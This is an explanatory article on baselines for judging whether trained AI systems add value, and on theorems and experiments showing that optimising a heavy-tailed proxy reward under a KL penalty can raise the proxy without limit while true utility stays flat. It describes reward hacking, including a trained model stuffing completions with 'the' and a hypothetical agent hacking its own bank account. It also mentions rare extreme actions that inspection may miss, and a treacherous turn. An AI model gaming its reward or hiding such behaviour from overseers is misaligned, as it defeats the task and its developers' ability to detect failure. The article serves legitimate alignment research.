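# Baselines for judging whether an optimised AI system adds value over its pretrained prior

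## What it means to add value over a starting point

In AI evaluation, a baseline is the level of performance from which an evaluator measures improvement. Developers improve systems mainly by optimisation, which means training a model towards a goal or generating many outputs and keeping the best. Any claim that the result is better relies on a baseline, and the possible baselines differ widely. An evaluator might compare the result with having no system at all, a system that acts at random, the model from which training began, or a capable system that pursues an unrelated goal.

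In an invented example, a city considers letting an AI agent run the software that controls its water network, and a single number measures how well the city fares. If the city's engineers carry on as before, without the agent, the outcome scores 0.50. An agent that issues random commands leaves the score at 0.49, because the control software rejects nearly all of them. A pretrained language model, connected to the controls with no further training, reaches 0.55. A highly capable agent that optimises an arbitrary goal, unrelated to water or the city, lowers the score to 0.02. No agent could score above 0.95. The system under test, which its developers made by training the pretrained model further, scores 0.56.

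### Policies, models and rewards

A policy is a rule, usually probabilistic, that determines what a system does in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns probabilities to responses (the actions) given a prompt (the situation). A pretrained model, or base model, has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, using a large body of text.

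Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the steps that usually follow pretraining. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on good responses that people have written. They then ask people to compare pairs of responses, and use the comparisons to fit a reward model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to shift the policy towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from a fixed reference policy.

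The reference policy is the starting point from which change is measured, so it matters which model is used. Many papers call it the "prior" or the "base model", but according to Liu and colleagues it is typically the model after fine-tuning on examples, not the raw pretrained one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), for example, used Llama 7B-chat, a model already tuned for conversation, as its "base model". In the water example, suppose the developers had first fine-tuned the model on records of the engineers' decisions, and that step alone had raised the score from 0.55 to 0.56. Reinforcement learning would then have added nothing, although a comparison with the raw pretrained model would still show a gain of 0.01.

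The developers care about the true utility, V, but they can rarely measure it, so they optimise a proxy reward, U. Kwa and colleagues define the proxy's error as X = U - V, so raising U raises some mixture of V and X. Suppose the city's proxy is a score computed from pressure sensors. The pretrained model's proxy score is 0.55, which equals its true utility, and the trained system's is 0.70. The proxy has risen by 0.15, but the true utility has risen by only 0.01. The remaining 0.14 is error, perhaps because the agent has learned to keep the pressure high near the sensors. All other scores in the example are true utilities.

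### Optimisation as reweighting

Training looks like building something new, but in the standard mathematical picture it changes the odds of outputs that the reference policy could already produce. If the objective is the expected reward minus β times the distance from the reference policy, the best policy has an exact form:

new probability of y = (reference probability of y) × exp(reward of y / β) / Z

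Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and β sets how strongly the penalty constrains the policy. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a belief update in which the starting model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. This interpretation is one reason the literature uses the word "prior".

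For example, an engineer asks the agent which of three pump schedules to run. The reference policy assigns probabilities of 0.50 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.25 to C, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2 respectively. With β at about 1.44, each extra point of reward doubles an output's weight, so the weights are 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying the probabilities by these weights gives 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00. Dividing by their sum of 2 gives the new probabilities, 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.50 for C. The expected proxy reward rises from 0.75 under the reference policy to 1.25 under the new one.

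A smaller β would move more probability to C. With no penalty, the policy would propose C every time. Korbak and Perez describe this collapse of the distribution as the unavoidable result of maximising reward alone. But an output that has zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability under any finite reward.

The distance in the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat (one bit is about 0.69 nats). For the three schedules:

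- A has halved, which gives 0.25 × log2(0.25/0.50) = -0.25
- B has not moved and contributes 0
- C has doubled, which gives 0.50 × log2(0.50/0.25) = 0.50

The sum is 0.25 bits, or 0.17 nats. A policy that always proposed C would be 2 bits from the reference policy. In the other direction, from "always C" to the reference policy, the divergence is infinite, because the reference policy sometimes proposes A and the other policy never does. KL divergence also doesn't measure whether the change improved the policy. If the rewards of A and C had been swapped, the same 0.25-bit change would have made the policy worse.

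Developers can get a similar effect without any training. In best-of-n sampling they draw n outputs from the reference policy, score each with the proxy reward and keep the highest. A standard formula gives the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the reference policy, in nats, as

log n - (n-1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses one integral to derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy. Each output has a rank u, the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher. A single draw's rank is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while the best of n draws has a rank with density n·u^(n-1), which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws gives log n - (n-1)/n. This is 1.40 nats for ten draws, 3.62 for a hundred and 5.91 for a thousand, so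 the divergence grows slowly while the compute needed for sampling grows in proportion to n.

Many papers have used the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The policy can at most return the good output every time, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the start, but the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The formula also overestimates the distance for the pump schedules, though by less. Best-of-4 proposes C about 68 per cent of the time, at a true distance of 0.56 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The error comes from drawing the same output more than once. Long texts seldom repeat, so the formula is close for them. If no output has a probability above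 one in a million, the error at n = 100 is below 0.02 nats, according to a bound that Beirami and colleagues derive.

### Why utility has no natural zero

KL divergence has a true zero, at the reference policy, but utility has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* illustrates this with a choice of holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 0.75. If they are assigned 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must be 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both describe the same preferences, including those over lotteries. In general, multiplying a utility scale by a positive number and adding any constant does not change any choice.

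Statements that depend on where zero is therefore have no meaning until someone fixes the zero point. Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam on the second scale, but the ratio is undefined on the first. Subtracting 2 from every entry on the second scale puts Amsterdam at -1, which makes it "bad" although nothing about Amsterdam has changed. Ratios of differences are the same on every permitted scale. For example, Bangkok is always three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

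Evaluators of the water network are equally free to choose the zero and the unit. One who sets zero at inaction, which leaves the engineers working alone, and counts in hundredths reports +6 for the system under test, +5 for the pretrained model and -1 for random commands. A colleague who sets zero at the pretrained model reports +1 for the system and -5 for the engineers working alone. The colleague's figures make the city's present arrangements look harmful, even though the two evaluators agree on every fact.

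Part of this problem comes from the data used to train reward models. In the usual statistical model, as Liu and colleagues explain, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The model predicts that people will choose the first response 88 per cent of the time whether the rewards are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Comparisons do fix the unit of reward, since doubling the gap raises the prediction to 98 per cent, but they do not determine where zero lies. A reward of zero therefore does not mean that a response is harmless, and a negative reward does not mean that it is harmful.

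### Four baselines

If the zero has to come from outside, it should come from a comparison that someone has a reason to make.

**Inaction** is arguably the best baseline for separating help from harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, draw that line at the value attained with no agent deployed, so a system that falls below it has made things worse. Deploying an agent that does nothing is a slightly different baseline, because the agent's presence can change what people around it do.

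Inaction can also be a dangerous baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a system driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Such a bad baseline hides other harms. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the agent stopped acting at any moment. A method that penalises only departures from inaction therefore attaches no penalty to spilling coffee in the car. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, uses as its baseline the whole distribution of states that could have arisen without the agent's actions, since a single run might be a fluke. The starting state would be easier to use, but it would attribute every natural change to the agent.

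**Random actions** require less knowledge of the world. A random policy chooses actions without regard to their effects, for example uniformly or by following an untrained neural network. In the water example, the result is close to that of inaction. This is often the case: a humanoid robot following a random policy falls over and stays down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the robot example and defines "contemporary value" as the best expected value of any policy that knows nothing of the environment or the goal. A random baseline must also specify the available actions, because random characters typed into a terminal do almost nothing, while random choices from a menu of valid valve commands could flood a street. Random play is also the starting point for scores that measure, in bits, how improbable an equally good result would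 be by chance.

**The pretrained model** is the natural baseline for a developer deciding whether the later training was worth its cost, because it isolates what that training contributed. Here the gain was 0.01. This baseline is a poor guide to whether the city should deploy the system. If the pretrained model had scored 0.40 and the trained one 0.45, training would have added five times as much value, but the city would still have been better off without either. A small gain also doesn't imply a weak system, since the trained model starts with whatever abilities pretraining gave it.

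**An optimiser of an arbitrary goal** is the least familiar of the four. An example is a very capable agent that maximises rewards an untrained neural network has assigned at random to states of the world. The states with the highest reward will probably look nothing like the present world, and the agent is able to bring them about. The same three researchers use the term "primordial value" for the best expected value from fully optimising a reward function that carries no information about the goal. Marklund and colleagues compare such an agent to people who clear a rainforest for their own purposes and harm the animals as a by-product. The agent is not malicious, and one that set out to minimise the city's welfare would do even worse.

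### The gain and the normalised score

A raw gain takes no account of how much improvement was possible. The normalised score corrects for this by dividing the gain by the room available:

(V - baseline) / (best - baseline)

It equals 0 at the baseline and 1 at the best attainable value, and it turns negative for a system that falls below the baseline. Because it is a ratio of differences, shifting or rescaling the utility leaves it unchanged. For the system at 0.56, with the best attainable value at 0.95:

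| Baseline | Its value | Gain | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.45 = 0.133 |
| Random actions | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.46 = 0.152 |
| Pretrained model | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.40 = 0.025 |
| Arbitrary-goal optimiser | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.93 = 0.581 |

The same system achieves 2.5 per cent or 58 per cent of the possible improvement, depending on the baseline. The larger figure is easy to reach, because an agent that did nothing would score 52 per cent (0.48/0.93) against the arbitrary-goal optimiser.

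Changing the baseline never changes which of two systems is better, but it does change the ratio between the value they add. Measured from inaction, the tested system adds three times as much value as a rival that scores 0.52 (0.06 against 0.02). Measured from the arbitrary-goal optimiser, it adds 1.08 times as much. Measured from the pretrained model, the rival has a loss of 0.03, so the ratio is no longer meaningful.

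The normalised score also has a weakness, because outside toy problems nobody knows the best attainable value, and an evaluator who guesses too high will make every system look weak. Some theoretical work avoids choosing a baseline by using normalised regret, which is the shortfall from the best case divided by the distance between the best case and the worst. Marklund and colleagues object that a shortfall from the best case cannot show whether a system did good or harm. If the worst case for the city is 0, the tested system has a regret of 0.41 and a system at 0.48 has a regret of 0.49. The second system leaves the city worse off than no system would, but the reader can see this only by also computing the regret of inaction, which is 0.47.

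Their definition of catastrophic performance measures harm on a second scale, which runs down from the no-agent value to the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The degree of catastrophe is the fraction of that distance a system falls. If 0.02 stands in for the lower end, a system that scores 0.49 has fallen 2 per cent of the way, roughly the harm done by the robot that knocks over a vase. A system that scores 0.26 has undone half of what separates the city's present state from an arbitrary one.

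## A theorem in which optimisation ends no better than the prior

Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas proved that, under certain conditions, optimising a proxy harder raises it without limit while the true utility ends at its value under the prior. They named this effect catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the water example, training raised the proxy by 0.15 and the true utility by 0.01, but the developers can't assume from these gains that training harder would benefit the city more.

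Their work began with forum posts in 2023. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats optimisation as selection, which means drawing outcomes from the prior and keeping only those with a high proxy score. The 2024 post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* and the conference paper by Kwa and colleagues study reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In both settings, the result depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount.

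### Heavy and light tails

The tail of the error X is the probability that X exceeds some high value x. X is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x increases, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows to infinity for every positive t. Otherwise X is light-tailed.

The normal distribution is light-tailed. A standard normal error exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws and 10 about once in 10^23. An error with tail probability 1/x² is heavy-tailed, and exceeds 5 once in 25 draws and 10 once in 100. The more important difference is how sharply the probability falls with one extra unit of error. About 1 in 40,000 normal errors above 10 also exceeds 11, compared with 83 per cent of errors with the 1/x² tail.

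Tails also determine how two quantities combine to reach a high total. Suppose X and V have the same distribution and must add up to 6. If each has a density proportional to exp(-x²), an even split of 3 and 3 has a joint density proportional to exp(-18), while a split of 6 and 0 has only exp(-36). A high total is then most likely to come from a moderate amount of each. If the densities are proportional to exp(-√|x|), the even split gives exp(-3.46) and the 6 and 0 split gives exp(-2.45), so a high total usually comes almost entirely from one of the two. For densities of the form exp(-|x|^c), the change between these two patterns occurs at c = 1, the exponential distribution.

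### Selecting for a high score

To illustrate the effect on selection, suppose half of the pump schedules that a model proposes have a true utility of 1 and the other half have 0. The proxy score is the true utility plus an independent error X, and the engineers keep only schedules that score at least t. A good schedule passes if X ≥ t - 1 and a poor one passes if X ≥ t, so the odds that a surviving schedule is good are P(X ≥ t - 1) to P(X ≥ t). The table gives the expected true utility of the survivors, which is 0.50 without selection.

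| Threshold t | Error tail 1/x² | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.73 | 1.000 |

With normal errors, harder selection always helps. A poor schedule needs one more unit of error than a good one to pass the threshold, and that extra unit becomes less likely as the threshold rises. With the 1/x² tail, mild selection helps, but strong selection loses nearly all of the gain. An error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so good schedules have almost no advantage at a high threshold. The exponential error is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, because each extra unit of error is always less likely by the same factor of e.

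Here the true utility could only be 0 or 1. In the general theorem V can be arbitrarily large, so an outcome might also reach the threshold because it is truly excellent. Kwa and colleagues prove that E[V | U ≥ t] still returns to E[V] as t grows, under these conditions:

- X and V are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. It means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high bar about twice as often as a single error does, since one extreme value is enough.
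- V has a lighter tail than X by more than a factor of t. Formally, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

The proof, which first appeared in the appendix post *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, divides the possible values of V into four ranges whose boundaries depend on a cut-off h that grows slowly with t. Nearly all outcomes have a V between -h and h. In that range the tail of X is so flat that each value of V is about equally likely to pass the threshold, so the distribution of V keeps its shape and its mean. Values below -h are already rare, and selection makes them rarer.

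When V is between h and t - h, both V and X have to be sizeable for the outcome to pass, and with heavy tails that is much less likely than one extreme error. When V is above t - h, the outcome passes almost entirely because of its true utility. Each of these outcomes has a true utility of roughly t or more, so even a tiny share of them would raise the average. This is why the theorem needs large values of V to be rarer than large values of X by more than a factor of t. If V instead has sufficiently heavier tails than X, the same proof shows that the average error returns to its prior value and all of the selection goes towards true utility.

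The companion theorem covers light-tailed errors. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the expected true utility of the survivors grows without limit as the threshold rises. The proof compares outcomes with V below some level c to outcomes with V above c + 1. The lower group needs at least one more unit of error to pass the threshold, and as the threshold rises, that extra unit becomes so unlikely that the lower group's share of the survivors goes to zero. This holds for any c, so the average eventually passes every level.

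### Rare events cost little under a KL penalty

Developers use the KL penalty partly in the hope that a policy close to its starting point will avoid regions where the proxy is badly wrong. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can't guarantee this. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an expected reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

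Suppose the error has the tail P(X > t) = 1/t². It exceeds 1,000 once in a million draws, and when it does, it averages 2,000. Now raise the probability of that event from one in a million to one in a hundred, and scale everything else down slightly to make room. The expected reward rises by about 0.01 × 2,000 = 20. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082 nats

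That is already small compared with best-of-2 sampling, which can use up to 0.19 nats of KL divergence. Further out in the tail, the same gain takes even less divergence, because each occurrence of the event contributes more and so the event needs less probability.

| Error above | Reference probability | New probability | Gain in expected reward | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.082 |
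| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |

The general proof works in the same way. Raising the probability that X exceeds t to c/t adds at least about c to the expected reward. The resulting KL divergence from the prior is at most roughly c/t times the negative logarithm of the original probability. For a heavy-tailed error, that negative logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises. For an exponential error with mean 1, it equals t, so the divergence stays near c however large t is. Adding 20 to the mean of this exponential error requires a divergence of at least about 17 nats, compared with at least 200 nats for a standard normal error.

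This statement is about distributions of reward, whereas a language model chooses tokens one at a time. It extends easily to language models because each token is appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof multiplies the probability of every complete text by a factor that depends only on its reward, then derives the token-by-token policy that generates texts with those probabilities. The divergence between the new and original distributions of texts is no larger than the bound for the rewards.

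True utility barely changes under such a policy. In the last row of the table, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy except in one case out of 100,000. If true utility lies between 0 and 1, its average can therefore change by at most about 0.00001. For utilities without an upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that if V is light-tailed, its expected value approaches the reference policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero. The proxy can therefore go to infinity while true utility ends up no higher than under the reference policy. The argument does not require X and V to be independent.

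If V is heavy-tailed too, the KL divergence doesn't limit how high or low it can go. When a reader asked about this case in the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one of the post's authors replied that any combination was possible, including infinite utility with negative infinite error. The author expected errors to have the heavier tail in practice, since reward hacking often produces very high scores. The reader expected the two tails to be similarly heavy, and concluded that almost nothing about the result is predictable without independence.

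The formula for the best penalised policy, which multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward / β), also fails here. With a heavy-tailed reward, the constant Z that should make the probabilities sum to one is infinite for every β. There is therefore no best policy, since a better one always exists.

With light-tailed errors, the formula can give a policy with high true utility. Kwa and colleagues state that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true utility of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The last step of their printed proof appears to assume what it should prove, but the result can be proved directly when both tails fall faster than every exponential. The factor exp(U / β) equals exp(X / β) × exp(V / β), so under independence V has exactly the distribution it would have if the developers rewarded true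 utility directly with the same β. The error adds to the KL divergence without reducing V.

### The tails of actual reward models

Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on the errors of real reward models. No real reward model is strictly heavy-tailed, because its limited context allows only a finite number of inputs, so its reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. They examined the proxy reward U because measuring the error X would require knowing the true utility V. A light-tailed U suggests a light-tailed X but doesn't prove it, because heavy tails in X and V could in principle cancel.

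They examined a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, based on Pythia 1.4B, and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens picked uniformly at random. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat generated.

| Reward model | Source of the text | Shape of the rewards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Approximately normal | Light-tailed |
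| Starling 7B-alpha | Random tokens | Heavier than normal, with one outlier | Unclear |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Llama 7B-chat | Approximately normal, skewed to the left | Light-tailed |

One of the researchers' diagnostics was the Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to estimate how slowly a tail falls. If the tail is heavy, the estimate should settle on a steady value. The estimate never became steady for Starling's scores of the chat model's text. For the random tokens, it stayed near 0.20 in one range and fluctuated in another. The researchers gave more weight to the chat model's text because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

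Tests of the same reward model thus gave a clear result with one reference policy and an unclear result with another. The theorem concerns the tail of the reward distribution under the policy that training starts from, so a test on one reference policy isn't enough to draw a conclusion about another.

Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for high-reward sequences directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method from research on attacking chat models that changes tokens to raise a score. The best sequence scored 2.2377, but its log-probability under the chat model was about -1,340 nats. A policy that produced this sequence 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaved like the chat model, would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from that model. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million chat model outputs would give the same divergence.

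Kwa and colleagues give the gain from that 1 per cent policy as 0.01 × (2.2377 - 0.3329) = 0.02571, but the left side equals about 0.019. They may have dropped a minus sign, since the printed result would be right if the chat model's average reward were -0.3329. With either figure, the gain is tiny for the KL divergence it requires, whereas a heavy tail would allow a large gain for little divergence. However, the search covered only a small part of the possible sequences, and the researchers don't rule out that a stronger method would find higher rewards.

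These reward models are old and small by current standards. More recent evidence is thin but supports the same conclusion. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that widely used open-source reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained for. Its experiments had to alter the training signal to produce heavy tails. It lists shifts in the type of prompt, poor calibration and occasional anomalous outputs as possible sources of extreme rewards.

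The case for worrying about heavy tails rests more on tasks where the reward comes from the outside world. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* cites financial returns, personal wealth and robot sensor errors, which all tend to have heavy tails. Agents that exploit bugs in a physics simulator can reach values thousands of times above normal, and a person who rates outputs on a scale with no upper limit could be manipulated into entering an enormous number. The post also describes a hypothetical agent that maximises its expected wealth through a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account, which would bring its owners no comparable benefit. These examples are reasons to expect heavy tails in future rewards, but none is a measurement of the tail of a reward that a developer has used to train a language model.

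### Experiments with artificial heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested the effect by building rewards with heavy-tailed errors. In a best-of-n simulation, they drew the error X and the true utility V independently, with V varying twice as much as X in most runs, and kept the draw with the highest sum. They increased n from 1 to 65,536 and repeated each selection 100 times. With normal errors, true utility rose steadily with n. With lognormal errors or errors from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails, it rose at first and then declined. In five of the six combinations with these heavy-tailed errors, the decline began at around 100 to 1,000 draws.

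In the sixth combination, the error came from a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the utility from one with 10 (more degrees of freedom mean a lighter tail). The researchers put the peak in true utility near n = 100,000, but that figure is doubtful because it exceeds the largest n they say they tried. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, true utility stayed close to its starting value throughout. The theorem describes only the limit, but the simulation shows that the decline can begin at sample counts a developer might well use.

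In the other experiment, the researchers trained a language model, Pythia 1B, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A reward model's score served as the true utility, and the researchers added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared to get the proxy reward. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to target a divergence of 0.5 and did not clip the rewards. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it produced completions crammed with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

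This experiment shows that a KL penalty can fail in a real training run when the error is heavy-tailed enough. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, because the researchers chose the error themselves. They also note that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

### When errors depend on the outcome

Independence is the least plausible assumption in the selection theorems and in the reassuring result for light tails under a KL penalty. It would mean that a proxy misjudges excellent plans by as much, and as often, as mediocre ones. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* itself calls the assumption unrealistic. More complicated plans probably have larger effects on the world and are also harder to evaluate, so both V and X would vary more among them. Some excellent plans may instead be easier to judge, such as a mathematical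 proof that a computer can check.

A commenter on the post made a more basic objection: a proxy usually works in the domain where people chose it and breaks down in others, so its errors are not random noise added to the truth. Smiling faces are a good sign of happy people in ordinary life, but not in a world full of lifeless copies of human faces. An expert may judge honest research proposals accurately but be unable to judge one written to manipulate the reader.

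If X and V are independent, selecting for a high proxy score also cannot push the expected true utility below the prior's. For any fixed error x, the outcomes that pass are those with V of at least t - x, and removing the lowest values of V cannot reduce its average. This holds for every x, so it holds overall.

Without independence, selection can be harmful even if the proxy is right on average at every level of true utility. Suppose 99 per cent of schedules have a true utility of 1 and the proxy scores them perfectly. The other 1 per cent have a true utility of -10, and the proxy's error on them is +100 or -100 with equal probability. The prior's average true utility is 0.89. If the engineers keep only schedules that score above 50, every schedule they keep has a true utility of -10. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a similar example in which the expected true utility falls without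 limit as the threshold rises.

Kwa and colleagues show that requiring only that the errors be unbiased and light-tailed at each level of V is not enough to repair the theorem for light-tailed errors. They give a counterexample in which smaller errors make matters worse. V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 if V lies between -1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so the proxy is perfect for all excellent and terrible outcomes.

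If the error had variance 4 everywhere, selection would work well. The expected true utility would be a fifth of the proxy score, so an outcome that scored 50 would be worth 10 on average. In the counterexample, an outcome outside the middle range can score 50 only if its true utility is 50, which is far less likely than an outcome inside the range having an error of about 49. Strong selection therefore returns only outcomes from the middle range. The researchers give the limit of the expected true utility as 0, but it is 1, because outcomes at the upper edge of the range need the smallest error to reach a high score. Their point still holds, because the limit is finite, whereas with independent errors it would be infinite.

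The example also shows that when errors are light-tailed and independent, excellent outcomes win partly because the proxy overrates them as much as it overrates everything else. An evaluator that became more accurate only for the best outcomes would remove that advantage.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that heavy optimisation of learned reward models lowers true performance, which shouldn't happen if the errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely cause, although they also allow that those reward models had heavy-tailed errors. A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), aims to formalise the problem without assuming independence.

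### Whether training would find such a policy

The KL theorem proves that policies with a huge proxy reward and a negligible divergence exist, but not that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues describe these policies as one family among many that score highly, and think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow during training. In that case, true utility might grow too.

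However, they expect trouble in some common set-ups, such as a fixed limit on the KL divergence or a penalty that developers adjust to hold the divergence near a target. The policy then has a limited amount of divergence to divide between giving better answers and hacking the reward more often, and it can also make each hack more extreme. Once most of the expected reward comes from hacking, halving the frequency of hacks would reduce the reward by almost half, but letting the quality of ordinary answers slip would reduce it very little. The researchers therefore think quality will probably fall back to about the level of the reference policy.

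Another objection is that developers would notice. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argued that the policy could learn to produce extreme outputs only if some occurred during training, and that rewards large enough to change the policy despite being so rare would be obvious outliers. The post had claimed that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference policy by watching its actions. Its author accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". He was still concerned about future training methods that optimise better and are harder to inspect, for example if an agent rehearsed situations internally where no one could see the rewards. He added that he had no particular sense that the field was heading that way.

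The tail probabilities also support the commenter, because the events that add the least KL divergence are the hardest to find. Making an error above 1,000,000 more frequent adds almost no KL divergence, but a policy that starts from the reference distribution would need about a trillion samples to encounter one. Training could still reach the far tail if the error rises gradually, so that each small step towards it earns more reward. The error could rise this way in the experiment with the word "the", because the model could add the word a little at a time. The failure there was also easy to see in the text.

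Even if training did produce a policy that behaved normally except for rare extreme actions, this would not be a sign of a hidden plan. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* contrasts this behaviour with a treacherous turn, in which an AI with its own goals behaves well until it has a good chance of seizing control. Catastrophic Goodhart requires neither such goals nor awareness of being in training. The trade-off between reward and divergence determines how often the extreme actions occur, regardless of when a coup would succeed.

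Developers can also prevent the problem by keeping the reward for every outcome between fixed limits, so that no single event can dominate the average. Squashing only the average reward doesn't help, because rare extreme events can still push that average up with almost no increase in divergence. Bounded rewards are common in video games, where researchers often clip each change in score to between -1 and 1. They are less suitable where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if its developers clip the profits and losses. Other remedies replace the KL divergence with a stricter limit, such as a cap on how much more likely any action may become.

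## Whether a random policy's average outcome is a harmless zero

A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, posted in May 2023, objected to the word "catastrophic". The theorem shows that extreme selection returns the expected true utility to its value under the prior, and the reader pointed out that this was its value before any optimisation. A company such as OpenAI might even find this reassuring, because it seems to prove that optimising a bad proxy does no harm in the worst case.

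One of the authors replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model that loses its skill at one task while learning another. Such a model does about as badly on the first task as if it had never learned it. The author agreed that cases where optimisation leaves the world far worse than it started are more important overall. The post's assumption that errors are independent of true utility rules those cases out, and other researchers had already formalised them.

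The author also questioned the reader's choice of starting point. A random policy is harmless because it cannot do much, and people go on with their lives. For a developer, however, the prior is the pretrained model, and alignment training that leaves the model no more aligned than before is a bad result. For a very capable system, the author suggested, a better prior might be putting the world irreversibly into a random state, which would be a global catastrophe.

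The theorem holds whatever the prior is worth, so it cannot establish whether a random policy's average outcome is a harmless zero. That depends on whether the randomness is in the agent's actions or in the resulting state of the world.

### Random actions and random goals

Suppose the water agent has a million possible policies. Of these, 980,000 leave the network as it is because the control software rejects their commands. The other 20,000 lead to 1,000 different outcomes, with 20 policies for each. One outcome is the best attainable and is worth 0.95. The other 999 wreck the network and are worth 0.02 each.

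An agent that picks a policy at random almost always leaves the network alone, and the average true utility is 0.49. If a highly capable agent instead receives a random goal, which assigns an independent random reward to each of the 1,001 outcomes, it brings about the outcome with the highest reward. The network's present state has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being that outcome, and the average true utility is 0.02.

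The two averages differ because the first is taken over policies and the second over outcomes. Most policies do nothing notable, but most of the outcomes that a capable agent could reach are bad. The commenter on the 2023 post was right about random policies. The author's remark about a random state of the world is right for a capable agent that steers towards an arbitrary outcome. Capability alone is not enough, because an agent that could do anything but chose its actions at random would score 0.49.

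Marklund and colleagues draw this distinction in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* using the contemporary and primordial values. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best that an uninformed policy can achieve on average. A policy is uninformed if it has zero mutual information with the environment and the true reward, so knowing the policy reveals nothing about either.

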